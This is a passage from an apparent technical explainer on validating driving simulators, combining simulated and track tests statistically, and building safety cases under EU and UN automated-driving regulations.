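A simulator needs its own verification and validation. Engineers verify it by checking that the program correctly implements the equations and other models its designers chose. They validate it by checking that those models are accurate enough for the intended use. The Commission's rules divide verification into code checks, estimates of numerical error and sensitivity analysis.

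One way to check the code is to compare it with a case that has an exact answer. The shuttle should take exactly 10 m to brake from 10 m/s at 5 m/s². The simple method of calculating motion gives 10.5 m with steps of 0.1 s and 10.25 m with steps of 0.05 s, so the error halves when the step halves, as it should with this method. If a programmer had typed 4.8 instead of 5 for the deceleration, the results would still settle as the steps shrank, but they would approach 10.4 m, so shortening the steps would not reveal the mistake without the exact answer for comparison.

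Most simulated situations have no exact answer, but engineers can still use the pattern to estimate the numerical error. The two results differ by 0.25 m, and halving the step removes half the error, so about 0.25 m of error must remain in the second result. Subtracting it gives 10 m. The rules require the manufacturer to document such estimates and keep the errors small enough not to affect validation. The manufacturer must also search widely for combinations of inputs that make the simulator unstable or its output unrealistic.

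Sensitivity analysis shows which of the simulator's parameters need the most care. The shuttle's stopping distance is

*s* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its deceleration. The derivative of *s* with respect to each parameter gives the effect of a small error in it:

| Parameter | Value | Derivative of *s* | Uncertainty | Effect on *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
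| Reaction time | 0.5 s | 10 m per s | 0.1 s | 1 m |
| Deceleration | 5 m/s² | −2 m per m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 1 m |
| Speed | 10 m/s | 2.5 m per m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.5 m |

The team should therefore measure the reaction time and the brakes more carefully before it buys a better speedometer. When there is no formula, engineers can estimate the derivatives by changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the simulator. This takes *p* + 1 runs for *p* parameters, according to the review of such methods in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026).

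Derivatives are reliable only for small changes. On packed snow, where the deceleration might fall to 2.5 m/s², the derivative predicts a braking distance of 15 m, but the true distance is 20 m. The Morris method reduces this problem by repeating the one-at-a-time changes from *r* random starting points, which takes *r*(*p* + 1) runs for *p* parameters. With 50 parameters and 20 starting points, that is 1,020 runs, or less than three hours at ten seconds each. A parameter whose effect varies widely between starting points acts nonlinearly or interacts with others. The method ranks the parameters by influence but doesn't measure their interactions precisely.

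### Comparing it with physical tests

A perfectly verified simulator can still misrepresent the real world, for example if its designers assumed dry asphalt but the campus has cobblestones. Validation therefore requires physical measurements. The Commission's rules suggest comparing simulation with measurement on single figures such as a detection rate, quantities that change over time such as speed, and events such as the moment when braking begins. The manufacturer may validate models of individual parts, such as the camera or brakes, or larger combinations of them.

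Testing a simulator only as a whole can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a simulated shuttle reacts 0.1 s too quickly but brakes too weakly, decelerating at 4.55 m/s² instead of 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the simulated and real shuttles both stop after 15 m, so a track test at that speed would miss both errors. At 5 m/s, the simulated shuttle stops 25 cm before the real one. Testing the brakes and reaction time separately would have revealed both errors.

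Validation should use measurements that weren't used to tune the simulation. If a team adjusts a simulated car's brakes until they match ten track tests, those ten tests can't show that the brake model is right. Developers of learned components hold back a test set for the same reason.

Even a physical test can be an imitation. To test sensors in rain, engineers often use sprinklers, and they usually describe the rain by the intensity set on the equipment. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, report measurements that an earlier project made at two test sites:

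| Site | Intensity set (mm/h) | Intensity measured (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

Suppose a team validates an accurate simulation of 50 mm/h rain against the CARISSMA test labelled 50 mm/h. The simulated sensors will perform worse than the real ones, because the real rain was much lighter than its label. If the team then adjusts the simulator to match the test, the simulated rain will degrade the sensors' performance too little, and the team will trust the simulator more than it should.

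The size and speed of the drops also matter. In one experiment cited by Xia and colleagues, a target returned fewer lidar points as the artificial rain grew heavier, but the number partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and their distribution. Xia and colleagues measured artificial rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m and found that it varied even within that space. They propose describing the rain along the path between sensor and target. Their method compares the drops with about 10,000 samples of real rain, and the lidar's response with recordings made in real rain. They rated two of the paths they examined as the best candidates, with artificial rain equivalent to about 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h of real rain.

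Once the team has measured the errors, it has to decide by how wide a margin the shuttle must pass in simulation. If the uncertainties in the shuttle's reaction time, deceleration and speed are standard deviations and independent, the uncertainty in its stopping distance is √(1² + 1² + 0.5²), or 1.5 m. About 95 per cent of errors should then lie within 3 m. If the simulated shuttle stops 2 m short of the pedestrian, it passes the test, but the real one might not stop in time. The Commission's rules require the manufacturer to carry the uncertainties through the whole set of tools in this way and to add a suitable safety margin. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that if a plausible error could reverse a verdict, it may have to remain unresolved until there are more measurements.

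If the 3 m of uncertainty comes from not knowing how well the real brakes work, more brake tests would reduce it, but more simulation would not.

### Credibility schemes

Simulator credibility is justified confidence that a simulator is accurate enough for one stated use. Annex III, Part 4 of the Commission's 2022 regulation bases it on five properties:

| Property | What the assessment covers | A question about the shuttle's simulator |
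|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulator can do, and the risks of using it | Can it show a pedestrian at dusk? |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces the target data | Does the simulated shuttle stop where the real one does? |
| Correctness | How sound its data and algorithms are | Does the braking distance approach 10 m as the steps shrink? |
| Usability | What training and experience its users need | Do the testers know that nobody has validated it for rain? |
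| Fitness for purpose | How well it suits the ODD and the assessment | Does it cover the campus's roads and the shuttle's full speed range? |

The manufacturer documents all this in a "simulation handbook", along with the simulator's assumptions and limits. The process is meant to define the range of uses for which the simulator is acceptable, rather than certify its quality in general. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking but left Part 4 unchanged.

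Part 4 sets no numerical limit on the difference between simulated and real results. The manufacturer sets the tolerance and must justify it for the purpose of the test. This is sensible, because an error of half a metre is harmless in some tests but changes the result of others, though it leaves much to the manufacturer's judgement. The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way outside them, which no finite set of track tests can guarantee. The extrapolation is weakest where simulation is most useful, in situations such as a child running out at close range, because nobody can test them with real people.

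Manufacturers must also keep every version of the simulator that produced data for certification, and be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. A change to the simulator or the system under test may invalidate earlier comparisons with reality. If the shuttle's team retrains the detector, the new network may respond differently to the simulator's artificial images even though the simulator is the same.

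In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported the publication of ISO/PAS 34506, which sets out a common method for deciding whether a simulator is suitable for testing automated vehicles. The method assesses how well the simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. An accurate simulator could therefore still fall short if its developers kept poor records or if testers used it outside its limits. Manufacturers can use the method to support applications for approval under new United Nations rules, but it doesn't replace those rules' requirements. Wayve, which contributed to the standard, hopes it will expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

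### Self-reported evidence and combined parts

Barbedienne and colleagues reviewed five earlier schemes and found two main weaknesses. Four of the schemes rely largely on what the simulator's developers report about their own work, with few ways for anyone else to verify it. These are NASA's standard for models and simulations, a maturity model by Oberkampf and colleagues, and frameworks from the industry association prostep ivip and the French research institute IRT SystemX, where several of the reviewers work. Self-reporting is a particular problem when a supplier delivers a model as a compiled file that hides how it works. The reviewers consider the fifth scheme, the EU regulation, a useful baseline, but general and qualitative.

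Their second criticism applies to all five schemes, which assess models one at a time and offer no systematic way to work out the credibility of several models connected together. Suppose the shuttle's simulator has four small faults:

- its camera images are slightly too clear, so the detector finds the pedestrian two frames too early (2 m);
- it leaves out 0.1 s of computing time (1 m);
- its brakes respond 0.1 s too soon (1 m);
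- it assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s² when the real figure is 4.5 (1.1 m).

In simulation, the shuttle stops 5 m short of a pedestrian who appears 20 m ahead. If any one of the faults were corrected, it would still stop at least 3 m short, so each model looks good enough. Together the faults add up to 5.1 m, so the real shuttle hits the pedestrian at about 1 m/s. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, they would partly cancel, and a typical total would be about 2.7 m. The developers of the four models can't tell from their own tests which figure applies.

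The regulation addresses part of this criticism. The approval authority may physically test the complete simulator, so it doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's word. The manufacturer must also calculate how uncertainties in the parts affect the final result, a calculation that separate assessments leave out. But the authority's tests are optional, and the manufacturer can choose to validate only individual parts. The calculation also includes only the uncertainties that someone has identified, so a team that has forgotten the computing time will not include an uncertainty for it.

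Track tests of the complete system are the best way to check simulated results when they are possible. Barbedienne and colleagues note that such tests are often impossible because the vehicle doesn't exist yet or because suppliers and manufacturers can't share their test data. For these cases, they looked for ways to measure how much each model affects the final result. Engineers can't remove the camera model from the shuttle's simulator to see what changes, as researchers do with neurons in a neural network, because the detector would have no input.

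The team could instead replace the camera model with a simpler or worse version, which Barbedienne and colleagues suggest but have not yet developed into a method. If the team blurs the simulated camera's images and the shuttle still stops in the same place at noon, the exact quality of the camera model matters little for that test. The team would have to repeat the experiment at dusk, when the same blur might make the detector lose six frames.

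## Combining simulated and real tests in one estimate

A simulator that gets every stopping distance wrong can still help engineers estimate how well the real shuttle performs, as long as its errors are consistent enough that encounters that go badly on the track also tend to go badly in simulation. To check this, engineers run paired tests, running each scenario both on the track and in simulation. They then run many more scenarios in simulation alone.

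Suppose the team wants to know the shuttle's average margin, the distance left between it and the pedestrian when it stops. The team draws 100 encounters at random from those it expects on the campus, stages them on a test track and measures an average margin of 3.2 m. The simulator gives 4.0 m for the same 100 encounters, so it overestimates the margin. The team then simulates another 900 random encounters, and their average is 3.5 m. Because the 4.0 m and 3.5 m averages come from the same simulator, the 100 encounters on the track probably happened to be easier than usual, and the shuttle's true average is probably below 3.2 m.

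Statisticians call an extra measurement used in this way a control variate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply the method to vehicles and robots with the estimator

*μ̂* = (1/*n*) Σ (*F*<sub>*i*</sub> − *βG*<sub>*i*</sub>) + (1/*k*) Σ *βG*′<sub>*j*</sub>

where *F*<sub>*i*</sub> is the real result of scenario *i*, *G*<sub>*i*</sub> is the simulated result of the same scenario, and *G*′<sub>*j*</sub> is the result of an extra simulated scenario. There are *n* pairs and *k* extra simulations, and *β* sets how much weight the simulator gets. The estimate is therefore the real average plus *β* times the difference between the two simulated averages. With *β* = 0.81, it is 3.2 + 0.81 × (3.5 − 4.0), or about 2.8 m. A constant error in the simulator raises both simulated averages equally and cancels out.

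According to *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018), the classical method assumes that the statistics of the control variate are known. Nobody knows the simulated shuttle's exact average margin, so the team has to estimate it from the 900 extra runs.

### What a correlation is worth

The best choice of *β* is *k*/(*k* + *n*) times the covariance of *F* and *G*, divided by the variance of *G*. The variance of the estimate is then

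(1/*n*) (1 − *ρ*²*k*/(*k* + *n*)) Var(*F*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the real and simulated results of the same scenario. It is 1 if the simulated results predict the real ones perfectly on a straight line, and 0 if they have no such relation. Real tests alone give a variance of Var(*F*)/*n*, so the middle bracket is the share of the variance that remains.

With 100 pairs, 900 extra simulations and a correlation of 0.9, that share is 1 − 0.81 × 0.9, or 0.271. The 100 real tests are then worth 100/0.271, or about 369 real tests without a simulator. Other correlations give very different results:

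| Correlation | Variance remaining | 100 real tests are worth | With unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 55.9% | 179 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 27.1% | 369 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 11.8% | 848 | about 5,000 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the team gains almost nothing by simulating more than 900 extra encounters. To improve the estimate further, it would need a better simulator or more track tests.

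The team also has to measure the correlation, and 100 pairs don't determine it very precisely. If the pairs show a correlation of 0.70, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.79, so the 100 tests could be worth anywhere from 144 to 227 tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, says that it takes several hundred pairs to tell two correlations apart.

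Errors in estimating *β* also add variance, which the formula leaves out. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated when this added variance outweighs the reduction from using the simulator. For normally distributed results and plentiful simulation, the combined estimate is better than one from real tests alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 pairs and 0.24 for 20.

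The formula uses the correlation between simulated and real results across scenarios for a particular policy (the program that chooses a robot's actions), but published correlations often measure something else. For example, *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between a learned simulator and real robot tests, calculated from the average scores of eight policies. A simulator can rank eight policies correctly without predicting which scenarios a particular policy will fail.

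### Intersections and a walking robot

Paired real and simulated tests are fairly easy to make for cars, because a car records its drives and a simulator can reconstruct them. Luo and colleagues ran the same driving software in real drives and in an in-house neural reconstruction simulator. They estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle from 138 paired events at intersections and 781 extra simulated ones. The correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.995. Real tests alone would have needed 807 events to give an equally precise estimate. Even with a perfect simulator, the estimate could not have been more precise than one from 919 real events, because 919 was the total number of events simulated.

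The variance fell by 70 to 83 per cent across two measures, at intersections and on curvy roads. The correlations were probably so high because each simulation started from a recording of the drive it had to predict. The distance to the nearest vehicle depends heavily on where the other vehicles were, which the recording includes. It would be harder to predict whether a detector misses a pedestrian, because that can depend on small details of the image.

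The method helped much less in an experiment with a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues commanded the robot to move at various velocities for two seconds and measured how far its velocity differed from the command. They had 200 pairs of real and simulated tests and 400 extra simulations, but the correlation between real and simulated results was only 0.07, so the variance of the estimate fell by only 0.3 per cent.

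They then used 50 of the pairs to train a function that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity. The correlation between predicted and real errors was 0.62, but only 150 pairs remained for the estimate, and its variance was about 6 per cent lower than that of the 200 real tests alone. According to the paper, matching this result without simulation would have taken 38 per cent more real tests, but that figure leaves out the pairs used for training. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 6 per cent reduction is equivalent to adding about 13 real tests to the 200.

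### Prediction-powered inference

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a closely related method for scientists who have a few reliable measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning system. An astronomer, for example, might have human labels for a few hundred galaxies and predictions for millions. The basic version sets *β* to 1. It averages the predictions, then adds the average difference (measurement minus prediction) on the labelled examples. Mani and colleagues note that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

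Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used simulated trials as the predictions. They tested a robot arm that had learned to pick up a tomato on other objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1. For the simulated trials, they built a three-dimensional model of each object from a single photograph. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 more tested only in simulation, the correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7, and the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers estimated that their method needed more than 25 per cent fewer hardware trials than real testing alone to reach the same precision.

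They also tested π<sub>0</sub>, a general-purpose robot policy, after further training on seven objects. When the objects could start in any of four positions, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59 and the method saved about 20 per cent of the trials. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared, although the robot, policy and simulator were the same. Without that position, the robot scored 0.98 on average, so its real results hardly varied and the simulator had almost nothing to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores had twice the variance of the real scores.

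Pairing simulated and real tests takes more work for robots than for driving, because someone has to put each object in the right place. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a tool that overlays the simulated starting position on the live camera image so the operator can match it.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports a check of combined estimates against 300 real trials, in which one robot-arm policy succeeded in grasping a block shaped like the letter E 65 per cent of the time. Three separate sets of 20 real trials gave success rates of 75, 55 and 75 per cent. Combining each set with its simulated counterparts and 1,000 extra simulations gave estimates of 70, 66 and 71 per cent, reducing the largest error from 10 percentage points to 6. Three sets are too few to measure the improvement well, and all three combined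 estimates were too high, but the errors shrank, as the theory predicts.

A narrower interval is useful only if it contains the true value as often as it should. Badithela and colleagues tested Sim2Val's method on artificial data with a known average, and in some settings its intervals missed the true value too often as the number of simulations grew. The method estimates its own variance from a small number of pairs, and that estimate can be too low. Mani and colleagues found a similar problem in a version of prediction-powered inference that chooses *β* from the same pairs it uses for the estimate. With 20 labelled examples, its intervals contained the true value 87 per cent of the time, less often than intervals from the labelled examples alone. Using separate pairs for the two steps helps, but makes the estimate somewhat less precise. Badithela and colleagues instead use intervals that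 are valid for any number of trials, provided that the scores have known limits and the scenarios are a random sample.

### Tests without partners

Many useful tests are not part of a matched pair, such as those run with an older version of the shuttle's software or on another campus. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of such tests to train a neural network that predicts a test's outcome from a description of the scene, such as the first camera image and the vehicle's speed. The method applies the network to many scenes from the place where the vehicle will operate, without running tests in them. It then uses a smaller number of actual tests from the same place to correct the network's average error, as in prediction-powered inference. Because these tests played no part in training the network, biased training data does not bias the estimate.

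The first experiment estimated the average error on German recordings of driving software that had already been tested on American ones. The error was the distance between the planned and actual positions after three seconds. Adding the American results and about 87,000 untested German scenes to the German tests reduced the variance of the estimate by 15 to 20 per cent.

The second experiment used 200 tests of the latest version of a driving program and 1,000 tests of each of five earlier versions. The variance of the estimate fell by 38.4 per cent, so the 200 tests gave about as precise an estimate as 325 would have given on their own. But neither experiment used a real car. In the second, closed-loop simulation took the place of road tests, and open-loop results, which take less computing, took the place of simulation.

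The third experiment did use a real robot, which stacked blocks. Luo and colleagues couldn't pair its trials with simulated ones because they had no equipment to measure the blocks' exact positions. Instead, they trained the network on 5,000 simulated trials of a different policy, adjusted it with 100 real trials, and photographed 200 further arrangements of blocks without running the robot. This also reduced the variance, because some arrangements, such as blocks that are far apart, are difficult both in simulation and in reality.

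### Averages and collisions

All these methods estimate averages, which can hide a serious failure. If the shuttle stops 3 m short of 99 pedestrians and hits the hundredth, its average margin is still almost 3 m. Luo and colleagues say in *Sim2Val* that engineers must also examine the worst results and known kinds of failure.

A collision rate is also an average, with each collision counted as 1 and each safe stop as 0, but the simulator then has to predict which encounters end in a collision. In the earlier example of 1,000 scenarios, where the simulator predicted only 5 of the 20 real collisions, the correlation between simulated and track results is 0.21. Even with unlimited extra simulation, the estimate from the 1,000 track tests would be only as precise as one from about 1,044 track tests alone.

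If the shuttle hits nobody in 100 track tests, the real results are all the same, so the team cannot measure how they correlate with the simulated ones. However many encounters it simulates, the team can say only that the collision rate is probably below 3 per cent.

### Changes in conditions and software

The pairs must also be a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose the simulator overstates the shuttle's margin by 0.5 m at noon and by 2 m at dusk, and a fifth of encounters happen at dusk. The average overstatement is 0.8 m. A team that ran all its paired tests at noon and set *β* to 1 would subtract only 0.5 m, so its estimate would be 0.3 m too high. Running more simulations would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove this error.

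Test teams often choose difficult scenarios on purpose, which breaks the same assumption. Luo and colleagues suggest that importance sampling might correct for this, but leave it to future work.

Badithela and colleagues' robot experiments have a related weakness. Their pairs used about 120 real objects, while the extra simulations used models from an online library. In the π<sub>0</sub> experiment with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 for the paired objects and 0.77 for the library objects. The method lowers its estimate because of this difference, on the assumption that the paired objects were easier than average. That adjustment is a mistake if the library is a harder collection. The researchers explain that no large collection of real objects with matching models exists yet.

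New software can change both the simulator's average error and the correlation. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, studied 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, running and walking, using a standard physics simulator in place of reality. A learned simulator ranked the policies well, but when two policies started from the same position, its errors for them were almost unrelated, with average correlations of 0.007 and 0.090.

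Two successive versions of the shuttle's detector might have more in common than those policies did, since many of the policies came from different training methods, but the team can't assume so. After retraining the detector, the team has to repeat at least some of the track tests before using the simulator to estimate the new version's performance.

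## Safety cases and what regulators require

Track tests, simulations and proofs each cover part of what can go wrong with the shuttle. Before it carries passengers, someone has to decide whether the combined evidence is good enough. Engineers set out the reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) lists the evidence a safety case should contain: a description of the vehicles and how they operate, a safety analysis, verification and validation results, and evidence that the company manages safety properly. Successful test reports alone are not enough, because the case also needs an argument that these items together are complete enough to support the claim.

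### A small case for the shuttle

Suppose the team has added radar, so the small braking network can get a pedestrian's distance from either the radar or the camera. The team claims that on the mapped campus roads, in dry daylight, the shuttle hits at most one in 100,000 of the pedestrians who step out 20 m ahead of it and stand still. A full safety case would also cover other distances and pedestrians who keep moving.

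| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle drives only on mapped roads, in dry daylight, at up to 10 m/s | Tests of the positioning, the rain sensor and the speed limiter | A lawn sprinkler wets the road under a clear sky |
| The camera detects the pedestrian in at least one of the first five frames, in all but 1 in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 recorded approaches to different people, with no failure | Nobody in the recordings wore a rain cape |
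| The radar does the same | The same 3,000 approaches | Reflections from a parked van hide the pedestrian's |
| The camera and the radar fail independently | An analysis of shared causes, such as a common power supply | A small child is hard for both to detect |
| The network commands full braking at any measured distance up to 21 m | A proof | A measurement is wrong by more than 1 m |
| The parts together stop the shuttle in time | Closed-loop simulation, partly repeated on a track | The simulator leaves out 0.1 s of computing |

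The earlier proof about the braking network covered measured distances only up to 18 m, so every sub-claim could be true and the shuttle could still hit someone. Suppose both sensors detect a pedestrian in the first frame, at 20 m, and then stop detecting them. This satisfies the sensors' sub-claims, but the network need not brake at 20 m, and neither sensor reports the pedestrian once they are within 18 m. Separate tests of the sensors and the network would not have revealed this problem. With a threshold of 21 m, any detection within 20 m triggers the brakes, even if the measurement is 1 m too long. The latest permitted detection, in the fifth frame, comes at 16 m, and the shuttle needs 15 m to stop.

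The combined failure rate must also stay within the claimed limit of 1 in 100,000 encounters. If each sensor fails in 1 encounter in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in one in a million. That leaves nine in a million for everything else, such as a brake failure. But if the radar also misses one in ten of the pedestrians that the camera misses, both fail in 1 encounter in 10,000, which is ten times the limit. The recordings can't rule this out, because by the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 approaches without a joint failure show only that joint failures occur in at most 1 in 1,000. The claim therefore depends on the engineers' analysis of shared causes, which is a matter of judgement.

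Engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters. The team can answer a defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim to avoid it, or accept it openly. For example, it could record 300 approaches to people wearing rain capes. If the camera fails in none, its failure rate for capes is probably below 1 per cent. If fewer than 1 pedestrian in 100 wears a cape in dry weather, capes raise the camera's overall failure rate by at most about 1 in 10,000. The missing 0.1 s of computing time is more serious because it uses up all of the 1 m margin.

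### AMLAS and the standards

Two rows of the table depend on a learned detector, and each would need a supporting argument of its own. Researchers at the University of York published a method for building one in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages:

1. Engineers state what the whole system needs from the component, and in which conditions.
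2. They turn this into requirements for the trained model, such as a limit on the share of approaches in which it misses the first five frames.
3. They specify the data, justify the choice, and set some aside for verification.
4. They train the model and justify how they did it.
5. They verify it against the requirements, using the data that its developers have not seen.
6. They install it in the system and check that it still works there.

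Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, which engineers fill in with their own evidence. The developers of SMIRK, the experimental emergency-braking system, followed AMLAS from start to finish. Their rule about sequences of five frames would still have chosen the wrong detector for the shuttle. AMLAS helps engineers check that each requirement has evidence, but someone has to judge whether the requirement is the right one.

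Several standards cover other parts of the case:

| Standard | Function | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Controls hazards caused by malfunctions | The brake computer crashes |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Controls hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned | The detector works as designed but misses a rain cape |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Adapts safety engineering to AI components in road vehicles, including their data | Which pedestrians must the training pictures include? |
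| UL 4600 (2020) | Lists what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address | Has the team considered people in costume? |

MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes that the car industry's ISO 26262 already requires a safety case. But ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it would have missed much of what went wrong in Tempe, where the software discarded the woman's tracking history as its designers intended. ISO 21448 addresses that kind of hazard. The European Commission's 2022 regulation makes the same distinction, using "functional safety" for malfunctions and "operational safety" for problems such as missed detections, fog and foreseeable misuse.

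UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and developers must deal with each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It does not set a maximum failure rate. The lists help developers avoid forgetting known problems, but they can't include problems their writers never thought of.

### Developers who argue for their own product

The developer, who wants to sell the product, usually writes the safety case. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson objected that people trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe.

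The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger but didn't. BAE Systems, which prepared it, had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

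Independent reviewers, the usual answer to such failings, do not always catch them. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, but the Nimrod case had an independent adviser too, the company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had not done its job properly. A reviewer who reads only what the developer chooses to submit will also find it hard to notice what is missing. In April 2026 the engineering body SAE proposed a more active role for the authorities that will assess automated vehicles under new United Nations rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the authorities could name situations that a manufacturer had not tested and ask for evidence about them.

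Another reply is to require safety cases to include doubts about their own claims. In the approach that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call Assurance 2.0, engineers search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they resolved each one. A reviewer can then see which doubts the team considered, and a case that listed none would look suspicious.

Listing doubts about a safety case helps with honest mistakes more than with bad incentives, because the developer still writes the list and can fill it with doubts that are easy to answer. A separate team that runs its own failure searches on the developer's simulator would be harder to evade. If that team finds a collision, the developer has to explain a specific event that anyone can replay. The developer's incentives are therefore a good reason not to accept a safety case on the developer's word, but a safety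 case is still needed to combine the evidence.

### The United Nations rules

International law on driverless vehicles now centres on the safety case. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26. Both apply to systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain (ODD), including those that can hand control back to a driver.

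The UN regulation and the global technical regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems have much the same technical content but different legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN regulations, which the EU, Japan and South Korea use, bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. A GTR is a template under a separate agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and how to adopt it into law.

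Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July 2026, the treaty's parties have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect on 30 January 2027. It will not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it won't apply the regulation yet.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Inside Global Tech describe these main demands on manufacturers:

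| Area | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Safety management | Run an audited management system that covers the driving system's whole life |
| Safety case | Present claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk |
| Simulation | Show that virtual test tools meet credibility criteria |
| Track and road tests | Use both alongside simulation, and cover reasonably foreseeable situations |
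| Monitoring | Record safety data, monitor vehicles in service and report significant safety events |

GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) reports that a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. This suits learned components, because a developer could train a detector until it passed any published list of track tests, and passing would show little about how well it detects pedestrians in situations the list doesn't cover.

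The simulation rules are demanding in places. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an American industry group, complained in *Comments re* (2026), its response to the draft GTR, that they extended to the qualifications of individual staff. Those qualifications matter, though, because a simulation engineer who doesn't know that the rain model is unvalidated can produce thousands of worthless results. A late proposal, dated 10 June 2026, would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

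Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would let assessors use the manufacturer's safety claims to help choose scenarios, and run those scenarios in simulation if the tools are capable of it. An assessor who read the shuttle's safety case above might test how the shuttle responds to a small child beside a parked van, which combines two of the case's defeaters. Running this test in the team's own simulator would give weak evidence if the simulator rendered children poorly.

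### How safe is safe enough?

The draft GTR required an automated system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance reasonably objected that nobody has defined such a driver in measurable terms or explained how to show equivalence. Even Waymo can't use its crash record to show directly that it meets this standard, because there are no mileage figures for careful drivers alone.

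Simulation and track tests can provide a more direct comparison in single scenarios. If measurements showed that an alert driver reacts in 1 s, that driver would need 20 m to stop the shuttle from 10 m/s, the same distance the automated system needs when its detector misses the first five frames. A manufacturer could turn that into a requirement, but would have to repeat the exercise for every kind of scenario and decide how to weigh better performance in one against worse in another. Under proposed guidance on the rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept. The guidance does not presume that any single approach is better, so two manufacturers could meet the same standard at different levels of safety.

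The EU's 2022 regulation instead defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than with "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations". This comparison is closer to what Waymo measures, and easier to satisfy, because ordinary drivers are not always careful.

The Alliance also criticised a clause in the draft stating that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". Even if the shuttle is not blamed for hitting people who step out too close for it to stop, a shuttle that fails to detect one pedestrian in 100,000 does cause collisions. On a strict reading it breaks the rule, however much safer it is than a human driver. The Alliance would prefer a ban on unreasonable risk, which is easier to reconcile with the statistics because no test can demonstrate a failure rate of zero.

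These complaints are more pressing in the United States because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, so federal standards must be objective enough for a company to determine whether it complies. A safety case that an official has to judge doesn't fit that system well. The Alliance nevertheless supported adopting the GTR. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is for now updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until the end of July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation.

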